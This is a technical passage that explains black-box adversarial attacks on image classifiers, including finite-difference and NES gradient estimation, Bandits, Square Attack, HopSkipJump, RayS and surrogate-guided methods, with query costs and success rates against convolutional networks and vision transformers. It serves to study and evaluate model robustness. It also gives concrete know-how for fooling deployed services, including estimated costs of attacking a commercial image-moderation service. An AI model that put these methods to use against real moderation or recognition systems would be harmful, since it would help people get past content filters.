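The most direct way to measure a slope is a finite difference. The attacker raises pixel value $i$ by a small amount $h$ and divides the change in the loss by $h$:

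$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image with a 1 at pixel value $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The estimate needs one query for each entry of the gradient and one shared query for $f(x)$. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so a full estimate takes 268,204 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry point out in *Prior Convictions* (2018). Twenty steps of PGD would take more than five million queries.

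A central difference measures on both sides of the image:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

The central-difference formula doubles the number of queries to 536,406 but is more accurate, because the main effect of curvature is the same on both sides and cancels. For the function $x^3$ at $x=1$, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.31 with the one-sided formula and 3.01 with the central one. Halving the step roughly halves the one-sided error and quarters the central one.

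*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made central differences usable by changing the image without first estimating the whole gradient. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. Each iteration of the attack picks 128 pixel values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their gradient entries, and updates those pixel values.

ZOO also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust. With at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet pictures. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, whose objective ZOO copies, fooled the model on all 150 with changes about a third as large in Euclidean distance.

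Targeted attacks took far longer. In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues tried to make the model classify a picture of a bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed, as a grand piano. They enlarged the search grid from 32 to 64 and then 128 pixels a side, and on the larger grids they sampled more often from regions where the perturbation was already changing most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the growing grid, it had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

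### Random directions

An attacker can also change every pixel value at once. Let $u$ be an image of random noise whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard estimator, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, set out, measures the slope along $q$ such directions and averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\mu u_k)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_k$$

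For a small $\mu$, the fraction is close to $g\cdot u_k$, the true gradient's slope along $u_k$. Multiplying by $u_k$ turns that single number back into an image. Any one of these images is a terrible estimate, but the errors cancel on average. The expected value of $u_j u_i$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel value and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)\,u_i\big] = \sum_j g_j\,\mathbb{E}[u_j u_i] = g_i$$

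If the gradient is (3, 1), the slope along the direction (1, −1) is 2. Multiplying the direction by its slope gives an estimate of (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel value. The slope along (1, 1) is 4, which gives (4, 4). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the exact gradient.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimisation method, reach almost the same formula by another route. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought the method to adversarial examples. NES doesn't try to raise the loss at $x$ itself. It raises the average loss over a cloud of noisy images centred on $x$, and the gradient of that average is

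$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $f$. Moving the centre of the cloud changes how likely each image is to be sampled, but not the image's loss. The attacker knows this likelihood because it chose the noise. For Gaussian noise, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the centre is $u/\sigma$, which gives the formula.

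Used as it stands, the formula is very noisy. Suppose the loss at $x$ is 2 and moving along $u$ raises it to 2.01. The sample contributes $2.01u/\sigma$, nearly all of which comes from the constant 2 and tells the attacker nothing. NES therefore pairs each $u$ with its opposite. If the loss is 2.01 on one side and 1.99 on the other, the constant disappears and leaves the useful difference of 0.02:

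$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big(f(x+\sigma u_k)-f(x-\sigma u_k)\big)\,u_k$$

This is a central difference along a random direction, at two queries per direction.

Ilyas and colleagues used the sign of this estimate in PGD to maximize the probability of the desired wrong class. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, their targeted attack succeeded against Inception v3 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. They reported using two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates. Part of that reduction may come from an easier task, since ZOO minimizes the size of the change and NES only has to keep it within a budget.

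They also report that in 2018 the company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for its image-moderation service, after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median NES attack would have cost about $22 and the bagel attack more than $9,000.

Some services return scores only for the few most likely classes, which makes targeted attacks harder because the desired class usually isn't among them. Ilyas and colleagues started from an image of the desired class and gradually changed it towards the original image, while keeping the desired class among those returned. When they could see only the top class and its score, they succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach for a targeted attack on Google's commercial image-recognition service.

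### How far apart should the measurements be?

A smaller $\mu$ brings the measured slope closer to the true one, until rounding takes over. Suppose each value of the loss can be off by $\eta$, and the loss has curvature $C$ along the direction being measured. The error of a one-sided difference with step $h$ is then at most about

$$\frac{2\eta}{h} + \frac{Ch}{2}$$

The sum is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\eta/C}$. If rounding shifts the loss by up to 0.00005 and the curvature is 1, the best step is 0.014, with an error of about 0.014. At a step of 0.0001, rounding alone could produce an error of 1.

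ZOO worked with that step of 0.0001 because Chen and colleagues ran the model themselves and could read its output at full precision. An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files needs steps of about one grey level (0.004) or more.

Rounded scores affect random directions less than single-pixel changes. Moving every pixel value by about $\mu$ typically changes the loss $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as moving one pixel value by $\mu$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 colour image that factor is 388, so the change in loss is much larger relative to the same rounding error.

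### Attention as part of an unknown function

These formulas treat a transformer as an unknown function from pixels to scores, so the attacker needs no attention weights or token gradients and doesn't even have to know that the model contains attention. Javeri and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 with a gradient-estimation method developed on convolutional networks and succeeded 76.5% of the time, using at most 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05.

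The slope measured from the target's scores is the sum of the contributions from the value path and the attention-weight path. The attacker can't separate the two, and so can't cut the attention-weight path as PNA does. This matters little, because PNA cuts that path to help examples transfer to other models, and an attacker who measures the target directly doesn't need transfer.

A finite difference with a large enough step can reveal a change in the output that the exact gradient misses. In the earlier two-token example with a saturated head, a tiny step would match the derivative for $z_2$, −0.0004, but a step of 2 would give 0.5, because the output doubles from 1 to 2. Steps that suit a photograph are much smaller, so this effect would matter only for heads already close to switching their attention.

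### How accurate is the estimate?

Suppose an attacker measures the exact slope along $q$ random directions that are all at right angles to one another. The estimate then captures the part of the gradient that lies along those directions and nothing else. A complete set would have $d$ directions, and the squared cosines between them and the gradient would add up to 1. Random directions favour no part of the gradient, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$, and $q$ of them add up to about $q/d$. The typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

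$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}$$

For a 224-by-224 colour image, $d$ is 150,528. A hundred directions give a cosine of about 0.026, a thousand give 0.08 and ten thousand give 0.26. Reaching 0.5 takes 37,632 directions, a quarter of $d$. The random directions in NES are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the result hardly changes unless $q$ is a large fraction of $d$.

Pairing uses two queries per direction, so the cosine here is lower by a factor of about 1.4 for the same number of queries. It is worth using when curvature would make the one-sided differences inaccurate.

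Even a cosine of 0.08 can be useful, because the attacker only needs the loss to rise. As with a surrogate's gradient, the cosine gives the share of the white-box effect that a small step achieves. For sign steps, the share is similar if the gradient's entries follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Unlike a surrogate's gradient, the estimate can't point in a direction that lowers the loss if the measured slopes are exact.

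Black-box attacks also tend to have far larger budgets than a white-box attacker would need. With a thousand directions and a budget of 0.05, the attacker gets about 8% of the white-box effect, roughly what a white-box attacker would get with a budget of 0.004, or one grey level. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' white-box attack with that budget cut the accuracy of undefended ImageNet models to 20% or less. The comparison is crude because the loss is not linear over larger steps, but it suggests why such poor gradient estimates work so well.

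In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient must be for an attack to work. They gave FGSM the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. About half of the random signs are also correct, so about 60% are correct in total, which should give a fifth of the white-box effect. With a budget of 0.05, this single step left more than 60% of images misclassified, although that count may include some that the model already got wrong. For a 299-by-299 image, an attacker would need about 10,700 random directions to estimate a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the true one.

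The attacker can spread the directions it tests over several steps. If the gradient stayed constant, the combined movement from ten steps with 1,000 directions each would be almost as well aligned with it as one step with 10,000, because the useful parts of the ten estimates add up while their random errors partly cancel. In practice the gradient changes as the image moves, and testing fewer directions per step lets the attacker update its estimate more often.

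The square-root law is hard to improve on without prior knowledge of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, when $q$ is much smaller than $d$, NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, which picks the shortest gradient consistent with all the measured slopes. Least squares is, in a standard statistical sense, the best estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge. However, attackers of image classifiers do know something about the gradient beforehand.

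### Neighbouring pixels and successive steps

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so an attacker can divide the image into square tiles, $k$ pixels on a side, and estimate one value per tile for each colour channel. With 4-by-4 tiles, a 224-by-224 colour image has only 9,408 values to estimate.

Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the true gradient and a copy averaged over each tile. Since there are now $d/k^2$ dimensions to search, the typical cosine becomes

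$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{q}{d/k^2}} = \rho k\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}$$

Tiling helps whenever $\rho$ is larger than $1/k$, the typical value of $\rho$ for a gradient of pure noise. If 4-by-4 tiles give a cosine $\rho$ of 0.5, the estimate becomes twice as accurate, or equally accurate with a quarter of the queries. Ilyas and colleagues measured $\rho$ on 5,000 ImageNet images and found that it was relatively high even for large tiles.

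But more queries cannot raise the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient above $\rho$, because the attacker never measures differences within a tile. ZOO's small grid has a similar drawback. Its attack on the bagel image failed at 32 by 32 pixels and succeeded only after the grid was enlarged.

Gradients also change slowly during an attack. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES nevertheless discards its estimate after each step and computes the next one from scratch.

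Their own attack, Bandits, keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. (In a bandit problem, a player learns only the reward for the move they made.) At each step the attacker draws a random direction $u$ and forms two altered guesses, $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$. It moves the image a short distance along each and submits both results. If the loss is higher for $v+\delta u$, the attacker shifts $v$ towards $u$, and otherwise away from it, by an amount that depends on the difference between the losses. It then moves the image along $v$ and carries $v$ over to the next step. Each step takes two queries. With tiling, $v$ has one entry per tile and colour.

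They compared the attacks on Inception v3 under an l-infinity budget, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, all successes | Average queries, images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, carrying over the guess | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, carrying over the guess and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that NES could fool, carrying over the guess saves 30% of the queries, and adding tiling raises the saving to 59%. The middle column shows no saving from carrying over the guess alone because that attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries and raise its average. Under an l2 budget, the average on the images that NES could fool fell from 2,938 queries to 999, a factor of about three, although the paper's text gives a factor of five.

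Attackers can also search a space that an image generator has learned. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs NES, Bandits and similar methods on the compressed code inside a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures. With 120 queries at each step of the attack, the four best methods reduced the average accuracy of eleven target models to between 12.1% and 16.7%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack tested. These attacks have no pixel budget, so the results are weak evidence about small perturbations, but they show that the old estimators still work in this space. Methods that changed every entry of the code in each query did best, which is the opposite of ZOO's approach.

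### Searching without estimating a gradient

A simpler strategy is to try a random change, keep it if the loss improves, and discard it otherwise. The attacker never estimates a gradient, and every query tests a candidate adversarial example.

In *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attack of this kind, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe randomly raises or lowers each colour by the full budget. The attacker then picks a square at a random position and randomly moves each colour inside it to the upper or lower edge of the budget. The attacker keeps the square if it shrinks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

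On a 224-by-224 image, Square Attack's first squares are about 50 pixels wide. They shrink on a fixed schedule to about 3 pixels by the end of a 10,000-query run, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. Square Attack is the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 and allowing up to 10,000 queries. SignHunter, a competing attack, estimates only the signs of the gradient. It does this by switching blocks of pixel values between the largest allowed increase and the largest allowed decrease, using progressively smaller blocks.

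| Failure rate / average queries | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% / 957 | 1.4% / 727 | 2.0% / 394 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% / 471 | 0.1% / 129 | 0.3% / 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 | 0.0% / 73 | 0.0% / 31 |

On VGG-16, the attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes fooled the model before any search began on at least half of the images that the attack eventually broke. The result is better evidence of VGG-16's weakness to stripes than of the search's quality.

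Skipping the gradient estimate doesn't save queries by itself. Suppose the gradient is constant and the attacker takes small steps in random directions, keeping those that help. After $Q$ queries, the attacker has kept about half the steps, and their sum has a cosine of about $0.56\sqrt{Q/d}$ with the gradient. One-sided differences would reach $\sqrt{Q/d}$ with the same number of queries. Square Attack's advantage must therefore come from which changes it tries.

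An experiment on ResNet-50 supports this. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered each change over random pixels and gave every pixel value its own sign, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401. Squares with independent signs took 153, and rectangles with one sign per colour took 93. Starting from random noise instead of stripes took 91. Solid blocks of colour therefore account for most of the gain, for much the same reason that tiling helps Bandits.

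Even the scattered version needed fewer queries on average than Bandits, which took 727 on the same model. One likely reason is that the scattered version always uses the whole perturbation budget, while an attack that follows an estimated gradient has to reach the limit gradually.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares with convolutional networks in mind. A convolutional filter covers a small square of pixels, and they proved that, for a given area, a square or near-square contains the largest number of complete filter positions. Their stripes also exploit a known weakness of convolutional networks. Neither argument applies directly to a transformer that cuts the image into patches.

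### Where the query counts stand

Square Attack remains a hard baseline to beat. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, reran it on Inception v3, where it succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 221 queries, close to the original result. The median was 31 queries. SimBA, an older random search that picks one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds or subtracts it, succeeded 84.8% of the time with a median of 1,021 queries.

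Javeri and colleagues set a stricter limit of 1,000 queries. On ResNet-50, Bandits succeeded 87.1% of the time and averaged 252 queries per success, while Square Attack succeeded 99.5% of the time and averaged 134. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) write in *Random Logit Scaling* that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, compared with thousands when the model returns only a label.

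The gap between median and average reflects a minority of images that take many queries to attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and found that some images took many queries whichever attack was used. Plots of the surrounding class boundaries suggest that these images lie unusually far from any other class. A service that cut users off after 100 queries would therefore protect some images and leave many others exposed.

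In the same benchmark, Square Attack was the best of the random searches, and SignHunter was the best of the attacks that estimate gradients from queries alone. Attacks that also use a surrogate model did better than both.

Krone and colleagues' own attack, RIBA, uses the results of past queries to train a tiny neural network, with a single hidden layer of six units, to predict the loss from the perturbation. It then follows that network's gradient, in place of the target model's, to choose the next perturbation to try. Between queries, it updates the network 40 times and the perturbation 120 times, all on the attacker's computer.

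On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, both RIBA and Square Attack fooled the model on every image. RIBA took a median of 50 queries and Square Attack 67. RIBA keeps using the results of all its queries, whereas NES discards each result after one step. RIBA therefore needs fewer queries than NES but more computation, which is little burden for the attacker.

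## What if the model returns only a label, and how do query attacks fare on transformers?

When a model returns only its top label, almost every finite difference is zero, because a small change to the input nearly always leaves the label unchanged. In the earlier linear model with a score of 4 for "panda", a random change of 8/255 to every pixel value typically shifts the score by about 0.012, and flipping the label would take a shift more than 300 times as large.

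When a model returns only a label, small random changes to an image are informative only at the boundary between two classes. There, about half of them cause a misclassification. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies, however distorted, and reduce the distortion while keeping the image misclassified.

### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on ImageNet models. The untargeted version starts from random pixel values, redrawn until the model misclassifies them, while the targeted version starts from any picture the model assigns to the desired class.

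The attacker then repeats two moves. They take a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and query the model. If the image is still misclassified, they take a small step towards the original and query again. They keep only the moves that leave the image misclassified.

The attack also uses the labels to set its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way, and stops when their size is close to zero.

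Boundary Attack never estimates a gradient, yet its median perturbation on ResNet-50 was about a third smaller in Euclidean distance than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is white-box. It was about 15% larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box attack. The first comparison mostly shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack's default settings, which were used here, were poor, because a white-box attacker could always run Boundary Attack as well.

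### Estimating the direction of the boundary

Boundary Attack wastes queries because it learns nothing from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejections to estimate a gradient. From a point $x$ on the boundary, the attacker tries $B$ small steps of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_b$ and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

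Here $\phi$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the image and −1 if it doesn't. The margin between the classes is zero on the boundary, so the label after a small step gives the sign of the slope in that direction. Multiplying by $\phi$ reverses every direction that led back to the correct class, so all the vectors in the sum point towards the misclassified side. Their components parallel to the boundary cancel on average, leaving the direction at right angles to it (the normal), which is also the direction of the margin's gradient.

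In the earlier example with a gradient of (3, 1), the slopes along (1, −1) and (1, 1) were 2 and 4, and together they gave the exact gradient. From labels alone, an attacker learns only that both slopes are positive. The estimate is therefore the unweighted average of the two directions, (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the true gradient.

Little accuracy is lost in high dimensions either. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived the average cosine for a closely related estimator that also uses only signs. For $q$ directions at right angles in $d$ dimensions, it is about

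$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}$$

Exact slopes along $q$ random directions would give a cosine of $\sqrt{q/d}$ between the estimated and true gradients, where $d$ is the number of input values. With a thousand directions on a 224-by-224 colour image, the cosine is about 0.08 with scores and 0.065 with labels. Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack probably go to finding the boundary and staying close to it.

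After each estimate, HopSkipJump moves the image along $\hat g$, halving the step until the image is misclassified. It then returns to the boundary by binary search on the straight line to the original image. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of that line's length. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the process converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other points can too.

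According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJump beats Boundary Attack on both perturbation size and success rate. One weakness is that its step $\delta$, which should shrink in proportion to $1/d$, may disappear on a large image when the attacker rounds the pixels to whole grey levels.

### Turning labels into distances

Another group of attacks searches over directions from the original image. For each direction $\theta$, the attacker uses binary search to find $g(\theta)$, the distance at which the label changes. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes gradually as the direction changes, so finite differences can estimate its gradient. The OPT attack uses this method, but each distance it measures requires a separate binary search.

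Sign-OPT, the estimator that Ma and colleagues analysed, needs only one query per random direction. The attacker tilts the search direction $\theta$ slightly, moves the same distance as before and checks the label. If the image is still misclassified, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. Like HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT combines these yes-or-no answers into a gradient estimate, but it estimates the gradient of the distance to the boundary.

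*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate. For an l-infinity budget, it considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of signs. It flips the signs in large blocks, then in smaller and smaller ones, and keeps a flip if it brings the decision boundary closer. It tests each flip with one query at the best distance so far, which rules out most bad flips, and runs a binary search only for those that pass. On several defences reported to have record robustness, robust accuracy was as much as 28% lower under RayS than under PGD.

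RayS can't run targeted attacks or use an l2 budget. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to speed up ray search, and *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted attacks.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

An attacker can also use the labels to train a surrogate whose gradients they can compute. In the method Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker submits images to the target, trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's labels, and runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. The attacker generates synthetic images as the surrogate trains, so they don't need the target's training data. Images that cross the surrogate's class boundaries are especially useful because the target's labels show where those boundaries are wrong.

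Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that this worked well for handwritten digits, where images of the same class look alike, but that nobody had shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Mahmood and colleagues made the task easier by giving the attacker real training images to submit. With all the CIFAR-10 training images and a VGG-16 surrogate, the attack left ResNet-56 with a robust accuracy of 4.8%, but a vision transformer kept 46.8%. (Their table says the transformer was ViT-B/16, while their text says ViT-L/16.)

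Labelling all 50,000 training images takes as many queries as five RayS attacks of 10,000 queries each. The attacker can then make any number of adversarial examples with the surrogate without another query, so a surrogate saves queries when the attacker wants to attack many images.

### Guiding queries with a surrogate

An attacker who has a surrogate can use its adversarial examples as starting points for a query attack. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested this with targeted attacks on models that return scores. On CIFAR-10, NES needed 1,091 queries per adversarial example when it started from the clean image and 340 when it started from the surrogate's example. On ImageNet, the number fell by 23%, from 18,797 to 14,430.

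The saving was larger on CIFAR-10 because 63.6% of the surrogates' examples fooled the target immediately, compared with 3.4% on ImageNet. For the ImageNet images that needed further queries, starting from the surrogate's failed example still saved about 21% of the queries. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, ordinary surrogates saved less than 4%, but adversarially trained surrogates saved 20% to 32%.

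Suya and colleagues also considered using the surrogate's gradient to guide the query attack's gradient estimates, but found that the two models' gradients were almost at right angles. Even a small cosine can save many queries, though. By the square-root law for query estimates, a surrogate gradient whose cosine with the target's gradient is $\alpha$ is as accurate as an estimate from exact slopes along about $\alpha^2 d$ random directions. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a cosine of 0.05 is equivalent to about 376 directions.

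The prior-guided random gradient-free attack (PRGF) exploits this by making its random directions lean towards the surrogate's gradient. If $v$ is that gradient scaled to length 1, and $w$ is a random direction at right angles to it, the attacker measures the slope along

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the surrogate, and setting it to 1 relies on the surrogate alone.

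PRGF needs accurate slopes, which are expensive to get from labels. Prior-OPT, the label-only method of Ma and colleagues, uses cheap one-query signs for the random directions and spends binary searches only on the surrogate's direction and on the combined random direction. The cosine of its estimate is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

With 200 random directions on a 224-by-224 image, a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's raises the estimate's accuracy from 0.03 to about 0.10. Because Prior-OPT measures how useful each surrogate is, a bad one should do limited harm.

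*Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the target's probabilities to correct the surrogate's gradient. It kept the surrogate's score gradients in the cross-entropy gradient but replaced the surrogate's probabilities with the target's. The attack then pushes the image towards the wrong class to which the target gives the highest probability. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the target, a budget of 8/255 and only five queries, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for PRGF and 35.5% for the best competing attack that used the same surrogate. Adding the corrected loss to existing surrogate-guided query attacks reduced the queries they needed by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9.

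Much of the 55.9% comes from ordinary transfer. Without any queries, MI-FGSM examples made on the same surrogate succeeded 47.0% of the time, and VMI-FGSM examples 65.3%. Square Attack reached 38.2% in five queries without a surrogate, slightly more than PRGF, probably because VGG-16 is so vulnerable to stripes. Yang and colleagues did not attack any transformers.

### Are transformers harder to attack with labels alone?

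Mahmood and colleagues ran RayS on individual transformers and convolutional networks. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and limited perturbations to about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

| Robust accuracy under RayS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 14.5% | 3.3% |
| ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel images | – | 25.9% |
| BiT-50x1 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Smaller ResNet (ResNet-56 or ResNet-50) | 0.8% | 3.1% |
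| Larger ResNet (ResNet-164 or ResNet-152) | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The transformers had a small advantage on CIFAR-10 and almost none on ImageNet at the usual image size. The 512-pixel model did much better, but its images have more than five times as many pixel values as 224-pixel images, which gives RayS many more signs to search.

Ma and colleagues tested newer attacks and models in 2025, measuring the adversarial examples' average Euclidean distance from the original images after a fixed number of queries. A smaller distance means a more successful attack. For scale, changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12. GC ViT, like Swin, limits some of its attention to local windows.

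| Average distance after 2,000 queries | ResNet-101 | ViT | Swin | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 21.2 | 25.3 | 53.4 | 35.8 |
| Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 22.7 | 39.4 | 29.1 |
| Prior-OPT with two surrogates | 6.5 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| Prior-OPT with five surrogates | 5.4 | – | 12.1 | 10.4 |

A ResNet-50 surrogate reduces the distance by two-thirds on ResNet-101 but by only a tenth on ViT. For transformer targets, the second surrogate is ConViT, a transformer designed to behave somewhat like a convolutional network. Adding it more than halves the distance on ViT compared with Sign-OPT. With both surrogates, Prior-OPT reached a distance of 4.9 on ViT after 5,000 queries, while Sign-OPT needed about 10,000 to reach 4.6. Choosing a surrogate from the target's family therefore matters for query attacks as well as for transfer.

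The type of transformer matters too. After 10,000 queries without a surrogate, the plain ViT (distance 4.6) was no harder to attack than ResNet-101 (4.8), but GC ViT (7.2) and Swin (9.9) were harder.

Surrogates don't always help. After 10,000 queries on ViT, Prior-OPT with only ResNet-50 as a surrogate reached a distance of 5.2, slightly worse than Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT even with two surrogates, at 17.1 compared with 13.9. Prior-OPT also improves slowly at first. After 1,000 untargeted queries on ViT, its distance was 26.5 with both surrogates, while SQBA, an older surrogate-guided attack, had reached 12.9 with only ConViT.

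### Removing noise patch by patch

Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, designed a label-only attack for transformers. They added random noise to photographs until a small ViT misclassified them, then tested how much of the noise they could remove from each patch. In many patches they could remove all of it without restoring the correct label, while in others even a small reduction restored it. Boundary Attack shrinks the noise everywhere at once, so a few sensitive patches can keep it from reducing the noise in the rest of the image.

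Their attack, PAR, divides the image into squares 56 pixels wide and removes all the noise from the square that contains the most. If the model still misclassifies the image, PAR leaves the noise out. Otherwise it puts the noise back and moves on to another square. Once it has tried every square that still contains noise, it halves the width and starts again, down to 7 pixels. The search took an average of 247 queries on ViT-S/16, after which another attack could take over.

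| Median distance on ImageNet | ResNet-101 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 58.6 | 96.3 |
| PAR alone | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| Boundary Attack | 16.3 | 21.5 |
| PAR, then Boundary Attack | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 35.1 | 65.8 |
| PAR, then HopSkipJump | 8.9 | 14.6 |

The transformer tolerates much more random noise at the start, and its final distances are also larger. But PAR helps just as much on the convolutional network, reducing Boundary Attack's distance by 55% there and by 48% on ViT-S/16. PAR's squares also don't match the transformer's patches, because their sizes (56, 28, 14 and 7) are not multiples of 16. PAR's advantage seems to come from concentrating the noise in a few places, which works on both designs, rather than from anything specific to attention.

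HopSkipJump did surprisingly worse here than Boundary Attack, by a wide margin. The limited number of queries may be one reason. Shi and colleagues also rounded every image before submitting it, as a real service would require, which may have erased HopSkipJump's tiny test steps. Sign-OPT uses similarly small steps and did even worse, with a median distance of 83.5 on ViT-S/16.

### Does choosing a model at random stop these attacks?

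Mahmood and colleagues got their strongest black-box result by pairing ViT-L/16 with a large BiT model and picking one at random to answer each query. Against the RayS attack, the pair's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Against attacks built on a surrogate trained on its labels, the pair had 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 26.2 points higher than a single model.

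The difference between the two models can't account for the whole RayS result. An image that fools only one of them succeeds half the time. On its own, the BiT model in the CIFAR-10 pair kept 3.7% accuracy under RayS. If RayS had fooled BiT as often inside the pair, the pair's robust accuracy would have been at most 52%. But the pair gained 66.5 points, so its robust accuracy was at least 66.5%, and RayS must often have failed to fool either model.

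This is probably because random answers disrupt the search. RayS assumes that the same image always gets the same label. If an image fools only one model, a lucky answer can make the boundary seem closer than it is, and RayS then rejects good flips because they don't match that false distance.

An attacker could correct for this by repeating queries, for example by accepting an image only after ten misclassifications in a row. An image that fools only one of the two models would then pass with a probability of 1 in 1,024. This would add few queries, because the attacker can stop at the first correct label, which takes two queries on average for such an image. Only images that seem to fool both models would need all ten. SAGA, the white-box attack on both models, often found images that fool both within the perturbation budget. Mahmood and colleagues did not test RayS with repeated queries.

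The transfer results in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* show that the pair is weaker than the black-box figures suggest. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM examples made on ViT-B/32 left ViT-L/16 with 24.5% accuracy and the BiT model with 38.0%. A pair that chose between the two models at random would keep about 31%, far below both the 57% and the RayS result. The same calculation gives 28% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, examples made on the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 would leave the pair with about 54%.

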